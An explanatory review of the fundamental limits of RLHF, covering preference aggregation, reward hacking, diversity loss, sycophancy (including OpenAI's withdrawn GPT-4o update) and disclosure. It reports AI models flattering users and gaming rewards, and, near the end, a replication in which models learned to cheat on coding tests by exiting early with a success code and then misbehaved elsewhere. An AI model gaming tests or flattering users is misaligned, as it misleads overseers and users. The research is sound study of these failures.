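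Ratings would avoid this failure, because an evaluator who gave B a 10 in 40% of cases and a 0 in the rest would reveal its average of 4. But Casper and colleagues warn that ratings take more effort than comparisons, that people use rating scales inconsistently, and that the order of the examples affects the numbers. They therefore list a trade-off between rich and efficient feedback.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, two of whom also co-wrote the survey, proved a general version of this result later that year in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or what they noticed. With hidden context, a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of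 comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

The Borda ranking often matches the ranking by average value, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The two can differ when the variation is uneven, as with A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary regression on ratings does recover it, so the flaw in the A and B example comes from the kind of feedback, not from reinforcement learning.

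### One reward for people who disagree

The 40% in the example could be a share of labelers instead of occasions. If 40% of labelers value B at 10 and the rest value it at 0, the comparisons and the learned scores are the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 point from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant helps users by 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so a reward model would score it ln 4, or about 1.4, below other content.

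However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that an average that counts strong preferences in full could be harmful because it caters to the people with the most extreme preferences.

Casper and colleagues trace the problem to the usual mathematical description of feedback:

$$y_i=f(\mathcal H,\,x_i,\,\epsilon_i)$$

Here y is the feedback on example x, H is a single person, and ε is random noise. Real labelers differ from one another, but this description has nowhere to put the differences except the noise. The survey's appendix proposes a fuller version:

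$$y_i=f\big(v(\pi,x_i),\,\mathcal H_j,\,c_i\big)$$

It specifies which person gave the feedback (H_j), in what context (c_i), and what that person could see of the example and the model (v).

Casper and colleagues cite the 63% to 77% agreement rates published by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of disagreement. Carelessness and close calls also lower agreement, so the rates do not show how much of the variation a single reward ought to represent.

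Combining different people's preferences also creates a technical problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a type of model may fit each person's preferences but not the choices of the whole group. Suppose that half of the labelers score three answers 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The first answer then beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A single set of scores that matches those two figures predicts that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

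Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much the users of a model could lose. They divide the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve by the average that a training method delivers in the worst case. If each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a ratio better than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

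where κ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With κ at 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The ratio is then 2.5, so even the best method might achieve only 40% of the possible satisfaction.

The guarantee for RLHF is worse than this limit. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit by looking for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in comparisons, without fitting a single reward. Gölz and colleagues thereby separate the loss that comes from the comparisons, which would remain even if a developer gave up RLHF, from the loss that comes from compressing everyone's preferences into one reward. These results describe worst cases and do not measure how much users lose in practice.

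No algorithm can fully satisfy two groups who want opposite answers to the same question. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, where they call the problem's label "trivial" and describe the problem as a limitation of alignment itself. They compare it with democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be accepted more readily than the alternatives.

### Optimizing an imperfect reward

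Casper and colleagues argue that every reward model contains errors, because none reproduces people's judgments exactly and people sometimes approve of things that don't benefit them. Exploiting these errors is called reward hacking, and the over-optimization that OpenAI measured in 2020 is one form of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly an error in the reward model can take over. Ordinary answers correctly score 1. One kind of nonsense scores 3, but the SFT model writes it only once in a million answers. Under the formula for the best policy, the policy writes the nonsense about 2% of the time when β is 0.2 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.1. At β = 0.1, its KL divergence from the SFT model is about 14, the same as that of OpenAI's final 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy. A divergence that was harmless in one run therefore does not protect against a serious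 error in a different reward model.

Casper and colleagues cite a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that reward hacking should be expected by default under mild conditions. They also cite experiments in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable.

According to the survey's heading for this problem, optimizing an imperfect reward "leads to reward hacking". The claim in the appendix is weaker, that reward hacking "will always be a possibility". This fits OpenAI's 2020 experiment better, because light optimization against an imperfect reward model improved the summaries.

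### What "fundamental" means in the survey

Casper and colleagues describe the line between tractable and fundamental problems as soft. (Where they define it, the text states that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". A "not" is evidently missing, since their discussion section states the opposite.)

The appendix describes five of the 23 classifications as marginal. For example, careless mistakes by labelers are classified as tractable, although people will always make some, according to the appendix. Poor generalization by reward models is classified as fundamental, although better sampling would reduce it. Developers can reduce both problems but can't eliminate them, so the definition alone doesn't account for the different classifications. Vulnerability to deliberate attacks is also classified as tractable, even though no one had managed to guarantee protection against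 realistic attacks.

The label also depends on what counts as RLHF. The survey's definition covers any method that collects human feedback, fits a reward model to it and optimizes a policy against that model. It therefore includes training on ratings and comparisons made with AI help. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an earlier list of 20 problems by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the survey's authors, treats the plain recipe behind ChatGPT as insufficient for alignment, but RLHF as one part of a larger plan as potentially useful. Several of the survey's ten fundamental problems are easier to defend as limits of the plain recipe. For instance, accurate ratings would resolve the A and B example, and the method would still be RLHF.

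Abandoning RLHF does not necessarily solve a fundamental problem either. DPO falls outside the survey's definition, but it learns from the same comparisons made by the same fallible people, and in Gölz and colleagues' analysis it loses as much satisfaction as RLHF does.

Most of the ten problems extend well beyond RLHF:

- **Learning from limited data.** Any trained system can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and good data cost more than bad data everywhere in machine learning.
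- **Reinforcement learning.** Agents with hand-written rewards also exploit errors in them. Avoiding such rewards was one of the original reasons for using human feedback.
- **Human judgment.** Any method that relies on people's evaluations has to deal with tasks they cannot judge and with the cost of detailed answers.
- **Alignment.** Conflicts between people's values affect every attempt to decide how a widely used system should behave.

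In their discussion, Casper and colleagues describe only the two problems of joint training as "rather unique to RLHF", and they consider both tractable, so by their account none of the ten fundamental problems is unique to RLHF.

RLHF rewards a model for finding errors that get past its judges. Training a model only to imitate human-written answers does not, though the model may still repeat human errors. Casper and colleagues call for special caution with RLHF because people will struggle to notice many of its failures.

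The claim about power has the weakest connection to chatbots as developers train them. It concerns *optimal* agents, and real policies are not optimal. The survey's examples are also mild ones, in which a model might steer people away from difficult topics or flatter them.

Casper and colleagues' main recommendation is that developers combine RLHF with other safety measures that fail for different reasons, so that one catches what another misses. They admit that such measures may be hard to find, because many of the problems they describe are not specific to RLHF.

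### Flaws that the companies already knew about

The survey's introduction lists failures of chatbots trained with RLHF, including invented facts, leaks of private information, political bias, flattery, and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues write that many of these shortcomings are "known to research and product teams", but that little public work had organized them.

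They cite no source for this, but the companies' own publications support it for several problems. Ziegler and colleagues had reported that their labelers favored copied text. Stiennon and colleagues had measured over-optimization, and Saunders and colleagues had studied flaws that people miss. In August 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that it did not expect RLHF "to be sufficient to align" artificial general intelligence, though it called the method a core building block. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that popularized the modern form of RLHF, has described it as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems.

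In a summary of the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Casper (2023) wrote that many of the failures in released chatbots "were not foreseen" and had escaped the companies' safety evaluations. This is compatible with the survey's remark, since a team can know that people will exploit a model's weaknesses without predicting how. But the remark does not imply that the companies had anticipated everything that went wrong.

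Most of the problems had already been described in print by 2023, many of them in the laboratories' own papers. Casper and colleagues added a classification of the problems, an argument about which ones better engineering can solve, and proposals for disclosure.

### What the survey asks companies to disclose

Casper and colleagues ask companies that use RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical applications to disclose eleven kinds of information, to the public or to auditors:

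| Subject | Details to disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | What data the model was pretrained on; how the company chose and trained evaluators; how it chose the examples they judged; what type of feedback they gave; how it checked quality and agreement |
| Reward model | The loss function and the treatment of disagreement; results of evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the reward model fail |
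| Policy | Results of similar evaluations, including tests for risky abilities such as deceiving people |
| Wider safety measures | Internal and external audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correcting problems after release |

Each detail would point to a possible weakness. For example, if a company collected only comparisons, an outsider would know to look for cases like that of A and B. If its loss function treated disagreement as noise, the reward might omit the preferences of minorities. Casper and colleagues suggest sharing a detail privately with auditors when publishing it could help others copy dangerous capabilities.

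The laboratories had already published some of the information that the survey calls for them to disclose routinely. Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. had both described their labelers and reported how often they agreed. The US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions in July 2023, but only in an investigation after problems with ChatGPT had appeared.

A reader of the LessWrong post announcing the survey, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, asked whether the case for transparency was stronger for RLHF than for other safety techniques. One of the survey's authors replied that the main advantages were not unique to RLHF, although some of the listed details were. The items on audits, expected risks and monitoring would indeed suit almost any AI system.

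The list is better suited to assessing risk than to checking results. It does not include training code, the only place where the Hugging Face team could find several of the choices behind OpenAI's 2019 results. It also does not cover what text the policy and the reward model receive. A company could therefore provide all eleven items without revealing the kind of fault that Chandna and colleagues found in the reading experiment, where the reward model was never given the story.

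## Later evidence on the survey's claims

Some of the claims Casper and colleagues made in 2023 had little supporting evidence at the time. Researchers have since tested three of them: that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, that it teaches a model to please its judges, and that a single reward function cannot represent people who disagree. More evidence is also available now about what companies disclose.

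### Variety in a model's answers

Before 2023, researchers had measured the loss of variety in only a few settings, mostly by counting shared words. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured it more broadly and tested how well each stage of training prepares a model for unfamiliar inputs.

They followed OpenAI's summarization work, using LLaMA-7B, OpenAI's comparisons and a β of 0.05. They compared the SFT model, the PPO policy and best-of-16 selection from the SFT model's summaries. For general requests, they used the models released with AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer.

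RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But when models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles, all got worse by similar amounts, so RLHF kept its lead but did not generalize better. Its advantage was clearest on requests with several linked steps, such as sorting emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. The RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which may have led GPT-4 to favor them.

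Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about summaries of 25 news articles. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human judges preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the RLHF model's advantage on news articles depends on using GPT-4 as the judge.

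To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct words and phrases, compared meanings with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar sentences), and checked how often the summaries contradicted one another. Two sentences can mean nearly the same thing with few words in common, as in "He has a date tomorrow" and "Tomorrow he is seeing a girl", or contradict each other while sharing most of their words, as in "He is nervous" and "He is not nervous".

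The RLHF policy's summaries of a single post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but did not contradict each other much less often. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but only slightly. On general requests, early tests found no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The paper's broad conclusion about variety is therefore based only on summarization.

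The objective itself causes some loss of variety. If the SFT model writes two good summaries equally often, and they score 1.0 and 1.1, the best policy at β = 0.05 writes the second one 88% of the time. A higher β should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it as far as 1, both variety and quality fell. They do not explain the result. In theory, a penalty that strong should keep the policy close to the SFT model, so these runs may not have reached the optimum.

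They used the SFT model as their baseline, so they could not measure how much variety SFT itself had removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the base model instead in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 15 tasks. Think models reason at length before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

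| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in Think to its SFT data, which came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model. Olmo 3 also does not test RLHF as the survey defined it, because its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The results show that a model can lose most of its variety without any reinforcement learning from human feedback.

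Some of the base model's variety consisted of different wrong answers. It solved school mathematics problems 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the Think model. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. In story writing, 16 samples from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories and 16 from the trained models to about 2.6, but a model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

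Preference data can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can make a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. For preference training, it points to evidence that annotators prefer answers that are already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still score conventional answers higher, and more data of the same kind would not help.

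In 2025, Jiang and colleagues went further and argued that models from different companies had converged on an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and the weaver in 13.6%. Many rarer images, such as a candle and a glacier, also appeared. In answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues supplied, the river appeared in 90.2%.

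The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the concentration is real. How unusual it is remains less clear. Jiang and colleagues counted answers as converging if their similarity exceeded 0.8, and used answers to unrelated prompts for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the same threshold because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of their similarity. Neither group collected metaphors from people for comparison.

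The two 2026 studies disagree about whether developers can restore variety after training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot, but the only change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues reliably increased measured variety by changing the prompt.

### Pleasing the judge

In 2023 it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users. Two years later OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions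 on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

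An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that agrees, while the user signal gives 0.3 to the correction and 1.0 to the agreement. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the reward and the user signal for the rest, the correction scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.52. If the primary signal counts for 40%, the agreement scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.58.

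OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Because the company did not report a training run without the thumbs data, outsiders cannot tell how much that data contributed.

The explanation of why testing failed is better supported. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its trial with a small number of users used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so a flattering model could do well for the same reason it had earned a high reward in training. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it.

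The case supports the survey's claim that a model can learn to please people at their expense. But the earlier mix of signals had apparently limited this tendency, so how strong it is depends on where a developer gets the reward. Chandna and colleagues had similarly distinguished users' reactions from paid annotators' judgments.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the problem worse. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. If training finds the best policy for the reward minus the KL penalty, that share changes by

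$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction and β is 0.05, agreement rises from 30% of answers to 76%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 7%, so a starting model that assigns high probability to the correct answer is partly protected.

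The average score alone does not determine whether training raises or lowers sycophancy. Suppose corrections always score 0.3, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Corrections have the higher average, and light training, with β at 1, slightly reduces agreement. With heavier training, at a β of 0.2, the rare high scores dominate and agreement rises. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall under light training and wrongly conclude that more training would be safe.

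Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's wrong belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Under best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose on those questions as the number of answers to choose from increased, and fell on the others. That follows almost directly from selecting by reward, so the 30% to 40% figure is the more informative result. However, the answers came from a model told to agree or disagree, and may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

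They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. In the example above, this penalty equals the 0.1 by which agreeing answers were overvalued. They did not train a model with this penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

Their most practical idea is also untested. They suspect that sycophancy grows more when the person rating an answer also wrote the prompt, because that person may believe a mistake the prompt contains. ChatGPT's thumbs data come from users rating answers to their own prompts, while paid annotators usually rate answers to someone else's.

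Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that sycophancy and padding both arise because a reward model compresses many human standards into one number, and the policy raises that number in whatever way is easiest. This is more a way to organize known cases than a tested theory, but when the standards belong to different people, the compression can be analyzed exactly.

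### People who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people disagree, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count (their average share of wins). With three answers, this can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose A is a direct answer, B adds caveats and C only asks the user questions. If three of five labelers rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, most labelers prefer A to B, but the reward model ranks B first because B's average share of wins is 70% and A's is 60%.

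| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has a higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, although 60% do. If the SFT model wrote A and B equally often, the best policy at β = 0.05 would write B more than 400 times as often as A.

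The reversal depends on C, which is nobody's first choice. If labelers had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. A developer can therefore change which answer wins by choosing which answers labelers compare, even if the labelers' preferences stay the same.

Labelers could also exploit this. If the three who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists had long known of this incentive to misreport under Borda count.

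B is not obviously the wrong choice, since two of the five labelers rank A last and none rank B last. But developers rarely choose this voting rule deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains some voting rule, and that the usual RLHF objectives still behave like Borda count. DPO fits the same model of choice to the same comparisons, so switching to it does not change the rule.

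Nash learning from human feedback does change it, and would choose A here because A wins both of its comparisons. But it would also choose the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, which the high-income students preferred, because that answer wins 80% of comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or that the labels mix different standards. They tested the model on Anthropic's data, where some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. One version of the new model did so on 13.4% when answers were compared by the low end of their ranges, and its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

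Relying on the low end of the range works well when disagreement signals danger. It would do harm in the Pell Grant case, because the low end is the view of the students who do not need the information. Developers can use the method to detect a disagreement, but they still have to decide whose view should count.

Even with an accurate reward, minority views can disappear when the policy is trained. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyzes a setting in which the trained policy's odds of giving one of two answers equal the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer that answer. If 40% of people prefer an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it about 0.7% of the time. Experiments with Llama 2 and an older Meta model also found near-total losses of minority views. The starting model's bias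 causes the problem, so replacing the KL penalty with another standard measure of distance does not solve it.

### What developers disclose

In its posts on GPT-4o, OpenAI answers some of the questions on the survey's list. It names the kinds of reward signal, describes the tests before release and admits which test was missing. It does not give the signals' weights or report how any reward model performed. Unlike the InstructGPT paper, the posts do not describe the people who supplied preference data. OpenAI published this account only after the failure, though it promised to explain known limitations when it announces future updates.

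The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data and a copy of the model after each training stage, as it had for the earlier Tülu 3. This let Karouzos and colleagues identify where in training the model lost variety and check how far the training data overlapped with their tests, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-4o. But Olmo 3 is of little use for studying human feedback. Its DPO stage used about 200,000 preference pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct, some judged by GPT models, so the survey's questions about how a company selects and trains its labelers hardly apply.

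In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reproduced this work in March 2026 without knowing the details of Anthropic's training methods or coding tasks and without access to the weights of its Claude models. The rewards came from tests of the code rather than human preferences, but outsiders face the same obstacles when checking RLHF results.

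The team built its own version with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. The team left three loopholes in the programming tasks. One let a program pass by exiting with a success code before the tests could fail. In one experiment, the team described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them. In another, it first trained the models on roughly 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents about the loopholes.

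All four models learned to cheat in the first experiment, and both Olmo models did in the second. The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In the second experiment, one run of the smaller Olmo model misbehaved 65% of the time in the "Frame Colleague" test, but no more than 5.5% in three others. The team also found that training on the documents alone increased misbehavior in two of the four models, while Anthropic had found no such increase.

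The team could not determine why the results differed. It had used different models and tasks and a different training program, and had rewritten the grading instructions because the originals counted gibberish from small models as misbehavior. With Anthropic's code and tasks, it could have made these changes one at a time. The team released its own tasks, data, settings and trained models, but not its training code, which was tied to the institute's internal systems.
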